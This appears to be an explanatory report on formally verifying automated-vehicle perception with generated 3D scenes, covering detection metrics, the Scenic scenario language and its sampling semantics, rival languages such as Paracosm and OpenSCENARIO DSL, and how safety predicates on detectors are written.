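# Formal verification of driving perception with generated 3D scenes

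## What does it mean to verify a car's vision system?

An automated vehicle's software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description that the rest of the vehicle can act on, including the locations of cars and pedestrians. The part that finds objects in camera images is usually a neural network, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of programming by hand. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, checks a system against a mathematically exact statement of what it must do. Chip designers use it routinely, but applying it to a vision network is much harder, mainly because nobody has stated exactly what the network must do.

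One line of research gets around this by generating the scenes. Researchers write a program that defines a probability distribution over 3D scenes, and a game engine or driving simulator draws each scene as a camera would record it. A checker then compares the network's output with the places where the program put the objects. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a language for writing these programs, and much of the field builds on it.

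### What a detector returns

A detector takes an image, stored as a grid of numbers (three per pixel, for red, green and blue), and returns a list of boxes. Each box has coordinates, a label such as "car", and a confidence score. To grade the list, evaluators need the ground truth (the boxes a perfect detector would return) and a rule for when a returned box is close enough to a true one.

The usual rule is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

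$$IoU(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two share 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000 = 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, they share 3,000 and cover 7,000, and the IoU drops to 0.43. The common cut-off is 0.5, so the first prediction counts as a detection and the second does not, though a person looking at the picture would probably say that both had found the car. This cut-off is a convention, and *SSTN* (2021) reports that the image benchmark COCO averages over ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. The prediction with the 20-pixel error would pass at four of them.

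Once the rule is fixed, evaluators count true positives (*tp*, boxes that match a real object), false positives (*fp*, boxes that match nothing) and false negatives (*fn*, real objects without a matching box). Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{tp}{tp+fp}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{tp}{tp+fn}$$

If an image contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes, three of which match, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. A box with a 40-pixel error lowers both ratios because it counts as a false positive and the car under it counts as missed.

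Evaluators discard every box whose confidence score falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but cannot increase recall. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard summary, average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies.

None of these numbers is a safety requirement. They summarise performance over a whole set of images, and they give a missed car 8 metres ahead the same weight as one 80 metres away. A safety predicate is a condition that is true or false of each single scene, for example "the detector returns a matching box for every car within 30 metres". (Requirements that run over time need a formal language of their own, temporal logic.)

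### Testing, falsification, estimation, proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) starts from the textbook picture of formal verification. A verifier takes a model of the system *S*, a model of its environment *E*, and a property *Φ*, and determines whether *S* satisfies *Φ* in *E*. If it does not, the verifier normally provides a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails. In practice, people approach this question in several ways, which differ considerably in how much assurance they provide when they find no failure.

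Testing means running the system on chosen cases and recording what happens. Falsification means searching for a case that violates the property, often using earlier results to guide later tries. It is good at finding bugs, but a search that exhausts its budget without finding a violation does not show whether one exists. *Part-X*, a paper on search-based testing, calls this limitation a major obstacle to using falsifiers in certification. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsifiers also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored.

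Statistical estimation measures how often the system fails on scenes drawn at random from a stated distribution. If 1,000 independent draws produce no violation, the failure probability under that distribution is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Proof is stronger because it covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones, but it usually needs access to the system's internals. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, makes the same main distinction, separating sampling-based falsification and failure-probability estimation from formal methods.

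Most work on driving perception that is called "formal" tests systems in simulation rather than proving them correct. Seshia and colleagues apply "formal verification" to any technique that uses some aspect of formal methods, including simulation that searches for violations of a formal requirement, and they note that others prefer the term "semi-formal". Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe their toolkit as centred on "simulation guided by formal models and specifications", which is a fair description of the whole field. The scenes and the requirement are described formally, but the check consists of running a simulator and looking at the result. For vehicles with learned components and complicated dynamics, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, write that "one cannot expect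 to prove system correctness".

In 2016, Seshia and colleagues defined Verified AI as the goal of designing systems that are provably correct with respect to mathematical requirements. Their July 2020 revision relaxed this goal to "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness".

### Why ordinary verification stalls on perception

All three of the verifier's inputs cause problems, and the property causes the most. To verify a sorting routine, an engineer specifies that the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. To verify a car detector, the engineer would need a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image contains a car, and nobody can write one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian in terms of leg, torso, arm and head, and concludes that this only replaces one concept that can't be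 specified with four more. The paper calls this the grounding problem. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes using simulators to specify perception systems, adds that a definition would have to hold across weather, camera angle and lighting.

It is still possible to define a specification directly on pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network to recognise stop signs and using it as the specification, so that the driving network must brake whenever the second network outputs "stop sign". This gives a verifier an exact property to check. But the proof only shows that the two networks agree, and the requirement doesn't cover any stop sign that the second network misses.

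The more common fallback is to prove local robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to the pixel values of an image with a known correct answer alters the output. According to *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), this is the only kind of property that anyone can verify for learned object detectors, and the scale is still small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a detection benchmark that uses the well-known detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The detector in Fremont and colleagues' experiments takes images of 1248 by 384, about 177 times as many pixels. In July 2026, *LipSSD* (2026) described formal verification of detectors as not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

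Scale may improve, but robustness proofs have a deeper limitation. A proof around one photograph doesn't cover repainting a car or moving it two metres, because either change alters the pixel values enormously.

The problem with verifying a vision system over all possible images is that almost none of them is a picture of anything. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a verifier free to choose any pixel values always finds a counterexample, but that experts reject it because it is something like an image without textures, far from what a camera would record. The number of possible images is also very large. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia count 256^(1000×600×3) for a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Size alone does not rule out verification, though, since formal methods cope with very large input spaces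 in digital circuits.

Engineers must also model the car's environment. When they verify a device driver, they know the interface through which the outside world can affect it, so they can let the model do anything that the interface permits. This includes some impossible behaviour, but that does little harm. The same approach fails on a road, because if the other cars may do anything, one of them can always swerve into the vehicle, and no controller passes. Seshia and colleagues expect such models to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. They also suspect that it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone to model how each of them behaves.

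### Scene parameters instead of pixels

The 2016 paper sets out five challenges for Verified AI and pairs each with a principle. Two of the pairs apply directly to perception. For the property to be verified, the paper recommends specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of fully specifying the vision component. For example, the vehicle could be required to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving, which is easy to state exactly without mentioning pixels or neural networks. For the environment, the paper recommends finding assumptions that are sufficient for the requirement to hold and that the vehicle can monitor as it drives, so that it can react when they fail. The paper reports success at this only in simple cases.

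The generated-scene work depends most on the idea of a "semantic feature space", which is missing from the 2016 text but appears in the 2020 revision. This space consists of the quantities that describe the 3D world around the vehicle, called scene parameters, as opposed to the "concrete" space of pixels. For a scene with two cars, the parameters might be the position, heading, model and colour of each car plus the hour and the weather, which makes about a dozen quantities compared with 1.8 million pixel values. A renderer turns the parameters into an image. The same revision recommends writing the environment model as a probabilistic program, with probabilities where someone can specify or estimate them reliably and unconstrained choice elsewhere.

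In a single check, a sampler picks values for the parameters, the renderer draws the scene, and the detector processes the image and returns its boxes. The checker uses the same parameters and the camera's position to compute where the box around each car should be, then compares the two lists. Nobody has to write a formula for "car" over pixels, because the ground truth comes from the placement of the objects. The check also describes a failure in terms an engineer can use, such as a dark car six metres ahead at dusk, whereas a pixel-level verifier would return a pattern of noise.

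*CAMUS* similarly puts the simulator inside the verification problem, with the long-term aim of guarantees over every possible scenario. Seshia and colleagues, however, judge in the 2020 revision that an unconditional proof of safe operation would probably remain out of reach even if all the specification and verification challenges were solved, so they want safeguards at run time.

When scene parameters define the inputs, "car" means whatever someone has modelled in the renderer's 3D library, so the problem of defining a car remains. Fremont and colleagues used 13 car models from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A detector that finds all 13 in every pose could still miss a car that differs from them, such as one with a canoe on its roof.

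### The case for generated scenes, and the price

Real driving data is slow and expensive to collect, and someone has to label it before it can be used. Some of the most important events are rare, and some, like a crash, are too dangerous to stage. Fremont and colleagues note that a generator can instead provide correct labels in bulk, as many instances of a rare event as the designer wants, and full control over the distribution of the data. That control matters because it lets a designer create a test set entirely of rainy midnight scenes, or hold a scene fixed and vary only the colour of one car, which can't be done by collecting real driving data. Such tests are useful even for a detector trained only on real photographs.

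If a program scatters 12 cars uniformly over all possible configurations, most of the resulting scenes are absurd, with cars facing sideways or backwards or passing through one another. Somebody therefore has to write a scenario program that describes what a plausible street looks like.

Every result holds only for scenes the generator can produce. A failure rate measured on scenes that are half rain applies to that mixture, and a city with less rain will have a different one. If the renderer draws glare badly, the test reveals little about how the detector handles glare. This limits counterexamples less than clean results. When a detector misses a car in a rendered image, the miss is real, although the detector might not miss the same car on a real street (the simulation-to-road gap). A clean result provides no comparable evidence outside the generator's scenes.

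*CAMUS* cites a fatal crash of a partially self-driving car whose manufacturer admitted that the camera had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Anyone writing a scenario program today can include that combination in a few lines, but a program written before the crash would have produced it only if its author had allowed for trucks, white paint and a bright sky in the same scene.

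## How does a short program generate scenes of badly parked cars?

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language: its programs contain random choices, so each run produces a different scene. One of the first examples that Fremont and colleagues give is a car parked at a bad angle. In the current syntax, and leaving out a line that imports a library for the game, the program looks like this:

```
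ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

The first line creates the ego car, which carries the camera. The line doesn't specify a position, so the library's defaults for a `Car` place the car at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there.

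The second line picks a random point on the curb. The words `visible curb` limit the choice to the part in the ego car's view, which the library defines as a sector 80 degrees wide and 30 metres deep. An `OrientedPoint` is a location with a direction. Here the direction comes from the road, so `spot` is a point on the curb that faces the direction of traffic.

The third line picks +1 or −1 with equal probability and multiplies it by a number drawn uniformly between 10 and 20, giving an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to either side. Scenic measures angles anticlockwise, so with the curb on the right, a positive angle turns the front of the car toward the road and a negative angle turns it toward the curb.

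The last two lines create the parked car. They put it to the left of `spot`, with half a metre between the curb and its right side, and turn it by `tilt` relative to the road. (The official Scenic tutorial uses a quarter of a metre.)

### The distribution over headings

Let δ be the angle between the parked car and the road, in degrees. The program gives it the density

$$f(\delta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{20} & \text{if } 10\le|\delta|\le 20\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

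The deviation δ is zero on average, although no car has a deviation of zero. A car's compass heading is δ plus the road's direction at the car's position, so cars across a whole map can face almost any direction.

The half-metre gap is exact only for a car parallel to the curb. Scenic computes the position from the car's width alone and then turns the car about its centre, which brings one corner closer to the curb. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the centre sits 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 metres from the curb. After a turn of θ, the nearest corner is 2.25 sin θ + 0.9 cos θ metres closer to the curb than the centre is. At 10 degrees that is 1.28 metres, which leaves a gap of 12 centimetres. At 20 degrees it is 1.62 metres, so the corner sticks out about 20 centimetres past the curb.

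This matters because Scenic discards any scene that breaks its built-in rules, one of which requires every object to be inside a permitted region. If that region ended at the curb, Scenic would discard every scene with this car at more than about 13.5 degrees, and the tutorial's quarter-metre version would produce no scenes. The tutorial shows an image from that version, so the game's map presumably leaves some room beyond the curb. A reader couldn't work this out from the five lines alone. The program specifies the density above, but the generated scenes follow that density conditioned on every requirement, including those in the library.

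### Specifiers, and the order in which Scenic evaluates them

Phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing tilt relative to roadDirection` are specifiers. Each sets one or more properties of an object and may need the values of other properties first. For example, placing a vehicle half a metre from the curb requires knowing its width, which depends on whether it is a hatchback or a bus.

In an ordinary object-oriented language, the author would pick the model, look up its width, compute the position of the centre, and then pass both position and model to the function that builds the car. Alternatively, the author could write a special function for "car to the left of something", then another for every other combination of properties that somebody might want to set. Scenic's authors avoid this by letting people list specifiers in any order. The compiler draws a graph of which property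 needs which, and sorts it so that every value is ready before anything uses it. For the parked car, the order is:

| Property | Where the value comes from | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| model | default: a random choice among 13 | nothing |
| width | default: looked up from the model | model |
| position | `left of spot by 0.5` | width |
| heading | `facing tilt relative to roadDirection` | position |

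The compiler sets the car's heading last because the heading depends on the car's position. `roadDirection` is a vector field, so its direction varies across the map.

Some combinations have no valid order. If the program used `left of (0, 0)` instead of `left of spot`, the car's position would depend on its direction, which would still depend on its position. Scenic reports this as an error. There is no such cycle with `left of spot`, because `spot` has its own direction, which determines where left is.

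Two specifiers can also set the same property. `left of spot` specifies a position and an optional heading, the direction of `spot`, which an explicit `facing` overrides. Without `facing`, the same statement gives a properly parked car. A class default applies only if no specifier sets the property, and two specifiers that both set the same property non-optionally cause an error.

Scenic evaluates defaults separately for each object, so two cars in a scene usually differ in model and colour, but it samples a variable only once per scene. If the program used `tilt` for a second parked car, both cars would sit at the same angle to the road. The programmer would have to write `resample(tilt)` to get an independent angle. Forgetting this is easy, and each scene would still look reasonable on its own.

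The program is short mainly because the library supplies the map of roads and curbs, the traffic directions, a set of equally likely car models, and a distribution of colours that Fremont and colleagues took from statistics on real cars. Anyone writing a program who wants a different mixture has to override these defaults.

### Hard and soft requirements

Scenic's first two versions had three built-in requirements for every scene: objects had to lie inside the workspace (or a narrower region that their class sets), not overlap, and be visible to the ego car. The visibility requirement excluded objects that would not affect the image. Programmers can add their own conditions with `require`.

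Fremont and colleagues use `require` to generate scenes with an oncoming car. Their program puts a second car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the ego car and up to 10 metres to either side, facing along the road at that point. It then requires the ego car to lie within a 30-degree cone in front of the second car. The programmer can therefore scatter the ego car over all roads and keep the scenes that fit, instead of working out which places on the map have an opposite lane at the right distance.

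A hard requirement conditions the distribution on that requirement being met. If *x* is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires *x* > 0.5, then *x* becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1.

A soft requirement, such as `require[0.9]`, specifies that a condition must hold in at least 90% of scenes. A programmer might use one to ensure that a training set contains enough examples of some situation. Scenic enforces the condition with probability 0.9 and ignores it otherwise. The result depends on when Scenic makes this random choice.

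Suppose the condition holds in 10% of raw samples. If the tool chooses once per scene and sticks to the choice until it has a valid scene, the condition always holds in the 90% of cases where the tool enforces it, and holds one time in ten in the rest:

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.1=0.91$$

Now suppose that the tool chooses again after every rejection. On each attempt, the condition holds with probability 0.10, and the tool keeps the scene. With probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the condition fails but the tool isn't enforcing it, so it keeps that scene too. In the remaining 81% of attempts it discards the scene and starts over. The share of kept scenes that meet the condition is

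$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.09}\approx 0.53$$

The second method falls so far short because the tool was enforcing the condition in most of the discarded attempts, which leaves too many attempts in which it wasn't.

Scenic's *Scene Generation*, a page of the official documentation, shows which method the tool uses. Scenic first selects the requirements to enforce for the scene. It then samples any external parameters (values that an outside search tool supplies), samples everything else and checks the result. If it rejects the scene, it samples again but keeps the same requirements, so the right figure is 91%.

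The formal semantics in Fremont and colleagues' paper, read literally, gives 53%. It treats the choice of whether to enforce the requirement as one more random event within a run, discards every run that violates an enforced requirement, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The paper states that a condition with a soft requirement of *p* then holds with probability at least *p*. That is true of the tool, but under the written definition it is true only if the condition is already common. For *p* = 0.9, the condition would have to hold in at least 47% of raw samples. Anyone who reimplemented Scenic from the paper could easily end up with training sets that have far fewer of the wanted scenes than they asked for.

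### From one exact scene to any car on the road

A Scenic program can describe a single scene so completely that it reproduces that scene every time. In one debugging experiment, Fremont and colleagues start from an image that their detector got wrong and specify everything in it, including noon, very sunny weather, the car's model and exact colour, and coordinates to a tenth of a millimetre.

Adding the one-word line `mutate` to a Scenic program makes it generate a family of similar scenes. Scenic then adds Gaussian noise to the position and heading of each object, with a default standard deviation of 5 degrees for the heading. The line `mutate taxi by 2` doubles the noise for the taxi. Scenic adds the noise after running the rest of the program but before checking the requirements, so a mutated car can't end up inside another one.

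At the opposite extreme, a program specifies only two cars, which means "a car somewhere on a road, seen from another car". The badly parked car falls between these extremes, since it is far more varied than noise around one scene and far more specific than a random car. A programmer can write this kind of program by adding constraints to a general one or by loosening an exact one. Loosening is natural after a failure, when the programmer has one bad scene and wants to know how much of it matters.

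### How Scenic samples a scene

Scenic uses rejection sampling. It draws a scene at random, checks the requirements, and draws again if any fails. This works for any condition that the tool can compute, and it samples from exactly the distribution that the program defines, but it can take many attempts. If one raw sample in 500 is valid, Scenic needs 500 attempts on average, and if the requirements contradict one another, it would never find a valid scene. According to its documentation, Scenic therefore stops with an error after 2,000 attempts per scene by default. A program with one valid sample in 500 would hit that limit about 2% of the time.

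Before generating scenes, Scenic tries to remove parts of the map where no valid scene can exist. Fremont and colleagues call this pruning and describe four methods for doing it.

*Containment.* A car must lie entirely on the road, so the centre of a car 1.8 metres wide must be at least 0.9 metres from each edge, whichever way the car faces. Scenic shrinks the allowed region by that margin, which removes about a quarter of the candidate positions on a road 7 metres wide.

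Scenic uses orientation to narrow its search. Suppose a program needs two cars within 40 metres of each other that face in roughly opposite directions. The map consists of polygons, each with a single traffic direction. For each polygon, Scenic finds the others whose direction meets this requirement and keeps only the points within 40 metres of one of them. This excludes, for example, a long one-way street with no other road nearby.

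Three lanes of dense traffic need a certain width, so if a polygon is too narrow for them, at least one car must be in another polygon. Scenic can therefore drop every part of the narrow polygon that is too far from any other polygon.

*Reachability* applies to scenarios that run over time. If a car must enter an intersection within 10 seconds and can't exceed 15 metres per second, it has to start within 150 metres of the intersection.

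All four pruning methods are sound, meaning they never remove a valid scene, because a car at any removed position would have to break a requirement. Pruning therefore leaves the final distribution unchanged, since rejection would have discarded the same scenes. However, pruning by reachability needs a correct upper bound on the car's speed. If the bound is too low, it would remove valid scenes without warning.

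Pruning is possible partly because Scenic is less flexible than a general-purpose probabilistic language. Outside the code that controls moving objects, a program can't branch on a random value, as in "if the vehicle is a bus, put it over there". This keeps the geometry simple enough for the compiler to analyse in advance.

Fremont and colleagues report that pruning cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 3 or more in some cases. Every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred samples, which took a few seconds. This delay is modest for still images, because Scenic checks the requirements before the game draws anything. Repeated sampling is a bigger problem for scenarios that unfold over time, where the tool may have to run a simulation before it can detect that a requirement fails.

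### Into Grand Theft Auto V

Fremont and colleagues rendered their scenes in Grand Theft Auto V, which has detailed streets but no official way to describe a scene from outside the game. They wrote a plugin based on an existing tool called DeepGTAV. It calls the game's internal functions to create each car with the specified model, colour, position and heading, place the camera, and set the clock and one of 14 types of weather. The game then renders a 1920 by 1200 pixel image, which the researchers resize for the detector.

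The program can change only what the plugin exposes. It can change a car's color but not its shape. It can't change buildings or trees either, so the only way to get a different background is to move the whole scene elsewhere on the map.

In early versions of Scenic, labelling images from the scene parameters wasn't fully automatic. Scenic treated each car as a rectangle and counted it as visible if the rectangle fell within the camera's field of view, even if a building stood in front of it. Users had to remove the resulting bad images by hand, according to *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023).

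Scenic doesn't depend on the game. To connect it to another simulator, someone writes a small library of object types and map geometry, and an interface that sends scenes to the simulator. Scenic also has a driving library that isn't tied to one simulator, and Fremont and colleagues ran the same program unchanged in two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL.

### Cars that move

Scenic 2 added behaviours, which can describe a badly parked car that pulls out as the ego car approaches. A behaviour is a function that runs alongside the simulation. At each time step it returns actions for its object, such as a throttle setting or a steering angle, and then pauses until the next step. The parked car's behaviour would do nothing until the ego car is within 15 metres, then switch to ordinary lane following. Behaviours can make random choices as they run, including choices that depend on what other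 cars have done.

Interrupts let an author add exceptions to an existing behaviour without rewriting it. For example, a car might follow its lane, overtake when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead, and take evasive action when a collision is less than 5 seconds away. Scenic checks the conditions at every step. Later interrupts take priority over earlier ones, so the car can abandon an overtaking manoeuvre to avoid a crash and then resume it. Authors can also run whole scenarios one after another or at the same time, or have Scenic pick one at random. If a program gives a driver running a red light weight 2, and a jaywalker and a parked car weight 1 each, Scenic picks the red-light runner half the time, if all three are possible at that place.

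Adding behaviours to a Scenic program extends its distribution from scenes to pairs of a starting scene and a policy. The policy is a rule that selects the objects' next actions based on everything that has happened so far. The simulator, not Scenic, models the physics that turns those actions into movement, so Scenic can't predict where a car will end up without running the simulation.

### Scenic 3.0 and the tool in 2026

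The first two versions of Scenic described a flat world of rectangles, which ruled out some ordinary scenes. A robot vacuum cleaner couldn't be under a table, for instance, because their rectangles would overlap and Scenic would count this as a collision. Vin and colleagues rebuilt the language around three-dimensional geometry. Objects now have pitch and roll as well as a compass direction, and their shapes can be arbitrary 3D meshes. Scenic checks visibility by ray tracing, which means sending out lines from the viewer and testing whether any of them reaches the object without hitting something else first. These computations are slow, but Vin and colleagues report that shortcuts for the easy cases speed up sampling by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

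Scenic 3 also changed how specifiers combine. On a hilly road, `ahead of` alone could put a second car 10 metres in front of the first but inside the slope, while `on` alone would put it on the surface with no control over the distance. Scenic 2 didn't allow both together, since each sets the position. In Scenic 3, `on` can modify a position that another specifier has already set, by projecting it down onto the road.

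For driving perception, ray tracing matters most. Vin and colleagues show this with an automated vehicle approaching an intersection where another car, hidden by buildings, is about to cross in front of it. They wanted image sequences labelled by whether the crossing car is visible, and only from runs in which it stays hidden until it is close, because those are the hardest for a detector. Scenic 3 accepts requirements in temporal logic, so a single line can require that the automated vehicle can't see the other car until the distance is below 75 metres. In one of their runs, the car is completely hidden after 2 seconds and comes into view half a second later. Scenic 2 would have labelled it visible in both images, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to report cars hidden behind walls.

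The upgrade to version 3 also changed what some old programs mean. According to the Scenic list of changes, objects no longer have to be visible from the ego car by default, and the check that an object lies inside a region now covers its whole shape instead of only its corners. The list also describes a fix for placing one object to the left of another, where earlier versions ignored the second object's size, contrary to the documentation. This fix doesn't affect the badly parked car, because `spot` is a point without any size, but it does change the position of a car placed beside a taxi. Published results from Scenic programs therefore need a version number to be reproducible.

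Scenic is still being developed. The notes for version 3.1.0 list an interface to another driving simulator, MetaDrive, experimental support for simulated sensors, and tests with CARLA versions up to 0.9.16. The latest release on the package index PyPI is version 3.1.1, dated 7 May 2026. CARLA's documentation includes a guide to running Scenic programs on the version of the simulator that uses the game engine Unreal Engine 5.

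### Other languages for the same job

*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) takes a different approach to choosing scenes. A Paracosm program also describes a road, cars, pedestrians and weather, and runs in a game engine (Unity), but its author specifies ranges of values instead of the distributions used in Scenic. For example, light intensity might be anything between 0.2 and 1.0, and the number of lanes might be 2, 4 or 6. The number of lanes can vary because Paracosm builds its roads from pieces, while Scenic normally places objects on an existing map.

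The aim is then to cover the ranges as evenly as possible, and Majumdar and colleagues define exactly what that means. For parameters with a few discrete values, they use *k*-wise coverage: for any *k* parameters, every combination of their values must appear in at least one test. For continuous parameters, they use dispersion, the volume of the largest box in the parameter space that contains no test:

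$$\text{dispersion}(A)=\sup\{\text{vol}(B)\;:\;B\cap A=\emptyset\}$$

Here *A* is the set of tests, *B* is any box with sides parallel to the axes, and each parameter runs from 0 to 1. Random sampling is good enough for discrete parameters. Three yes-or-no parameters have eight combinations, and the chance that 100 random tests miss any of them is about 1 in 80,000. For continuous parameters, random points tend to cluster and leave holes, so Paracosm uses a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads out evenly. In a test with a jaywalking pedestrian and two continuous parameters, the largest hole took up 9.2% of the space with 100 random points and 4.1% with 100 Halton points. The Halton tests also found more collisions (10 against 7), though the difference could easily be chance.

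In another experiment, which tests perception directly, Majumdar and colleagues trained a network to mark which pixels of an image belong to the road, using 191 images from a two-lane road at noon with five other cars. They then varied the number of lanes, the number of cars and the lighting. Under the training conditions, the network found 70% of the road pixels and wrongly marked 5% of the other pixels as road. In evening light, with nothing else changed, those figures were 53% and 22%. On an empty four-lane road at noon, they were 83% and 21%. Each combination had only 10 to 16 images, so the exact figures are rough, but the drop in evening light appears in all four comparisons.

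Good coverage is a sensible goal when nobody knows how common each condition is, but it does not provide a failure probability. The 10 collisions in 100 Halton tests mean that about a tenth of the chosen ranges is dangerous, but they don't measure how often a pedestrian on a real street walks at that speed and steps out at that distance. Scenic can express such frequencies if the programmer knows them. Fremont and colleagues list the lack of distributions among Paracosm's weaknesses, along with the lack of interrupts and declarative constraints such as `require`. They are comparing it with their own language, but these are factual differences in what a programmer can write.

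The Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL), which the company Foretellix published in 2020, is closer to Scenic. It has declarative constraints and ways to combine scenarios, but distributions are optional. Fremont and colleagues add that Scenic describes geometry at a higher level and isn't limited to driving.

M-SDL's successor is OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard from the automotive standards body ASAM. As ASAM's *Types* explains, the language is statically typed, so a tool can catch errors such as a speed used in place of a distance before the program runs. Scenic compiles to Python and leaves more of these errors to be found later.

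The two also differ in how their tools find a scene. Foretellix documents a generator that solves the constraints in an OpenSCENARIO file instead of guessing and checking. When constraints conflict, it reports which ones. In the documentation's example, a vehicle has to start 10 to 20 metres from the beginning of a road and finish 50 to 100 metres before its end, and the tool identifies those two lines as the contradiction. Given an equivalent program, Scenic would normally make its 2,000 attempts and stop with an error that doesn't identify the cause. A solver can also find valid scenes that are too rare for rejection sampling to hit. But solving constraints does not by itself determine how often each solution comes up, and a failure rate means little without those frequencies. Rejection sampling is wasteful, but it guarantees that scenes appear as often as the program specifies.

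## How is a safety requirement on perception written down?

Suppose that a scenario program produces a scene *m*, with a taxi and a badly parked hatchback at dusk. The renderer turns the scene into an image, *g*(*m*), and the detector *f* turns the image into a list of boxes, *f*(*g*(*m*)). Let *V*(*m*) be the set of cars that the camera can see, and *B*(*c*, *m*) the true box around car *c*. The basic safety predicate is

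$$\varphi(m):\quad \forall c\in V(m)\;\;\exists b\in f(g(m)):\;\; IoU\big(b,\,B(c,m)\big)>0.5$$

In words, for every visible car, the perception system must return a box whose IoU with the car's true box is above 0.5. The formula contains no pixel values because the true boxes come from the scene parameters.

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) tested a detector this way with a simple generator that pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads. Its 14 parameters include the background, the number of cars, their positions and the brightness. The images are much cruder than a game engine's, but the true boxes are still exact because the generator sets each car's position and size.

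The formula needs some repairs before it is usable. It has to define "visible" for cases such as a car with only a wing mirror showing from behind a van. It also doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that returned every possible box would satisfy it. And if one car stands partly behind another, a single box can overlap both true boxes by more than 0.5, so the formula has to match predicted boxes to true boxes one to one.

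### Three tasks for one predicate

Let *M* be the set of scenes that the scenario program can produce, and *D* the distribution that it defines over them. The predicate then gives an exact form to three of the approaches from the start of the report:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{falsification:}&\quad \text{find } m\in M \text{ such that } \varphi(m) \text{ is false}\\ \text{estimation:}&\quad \text{compute } \Pr_{m\sim D}\big[\varphi(m)\text{ is false}\big]\\ \text{proof:}&\quad \text{show that } \varphi(m) \text{ is true for all } m\in M\end{aligned}$$

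Only estimation depends on how likely each scene is. Suppose a detector misses the badly parked car whenever its angle to the road exceeds 18 degrees. The program draws the angle uniformly between 10 and 20 degrees, so the failure probability is 20%. If the author instead assumed that small angles are more common, and used a density that falls linearly to zero at 20 degrees, the failure probability would drop to 4%, even though the detector and its counterexamples would be the same.

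The proof task is the hardest to state in a form a verifier can handle, because *g* is an entire game engine. *CAMUS* keeps the simulator inside the property. *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces it with a neural network that draws images from scene parameters, so a verifier can treat that network and the perception network as one function and check a whole interval of scene parameters at once.

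### Requirements on a single image

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues count an image as a failure if the detector's precision or recall on it is below 0.75, so the requirement covers both false alarms and missed cars.

This threshold allows more missed cars when the scene contains more cars. The generator places at most three, so missing even one is a failure, since finding two out of three gives a recall of 0.67. With four cars, the detector could miss one and pass with a recall of exactly 0.75, and with 12 it could miss three. The same threshold would therefore be a weaker requirement on busier streets.

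A more serious objection is that a per-image predicate counts harmless errors and can pass harmful ones. A detector fails if it misses a parked car on the far side of a junction that the vehicle will never reach. But suppose the vehicle estimates the distance to the car ahead from the height of its box, a common method for a single camera. If the detector returns a box that lies inside the true box and has the same width but only 70% of the height, the IoU is 0.7 and the detector passes. Apparent height is inversely proportional to distance, so a car 20 metres away would seem to be 20 / 0.7 = 28.6 metres away. A controller that relied on this figure would brake too late, even though the detector had satisfied the predicate in every image.

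Per-image predicates also don't capture the order of the images, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in every tenth frame can have the same failure rate as one that misses her only in the last second before she steps into the road.

### Requirements on a stream of detections

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) point out that several sensors had detected her, but the perception system never classified her consistently, so the vehicle couldn't predict her path. They therefore require the system to assign a class to a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

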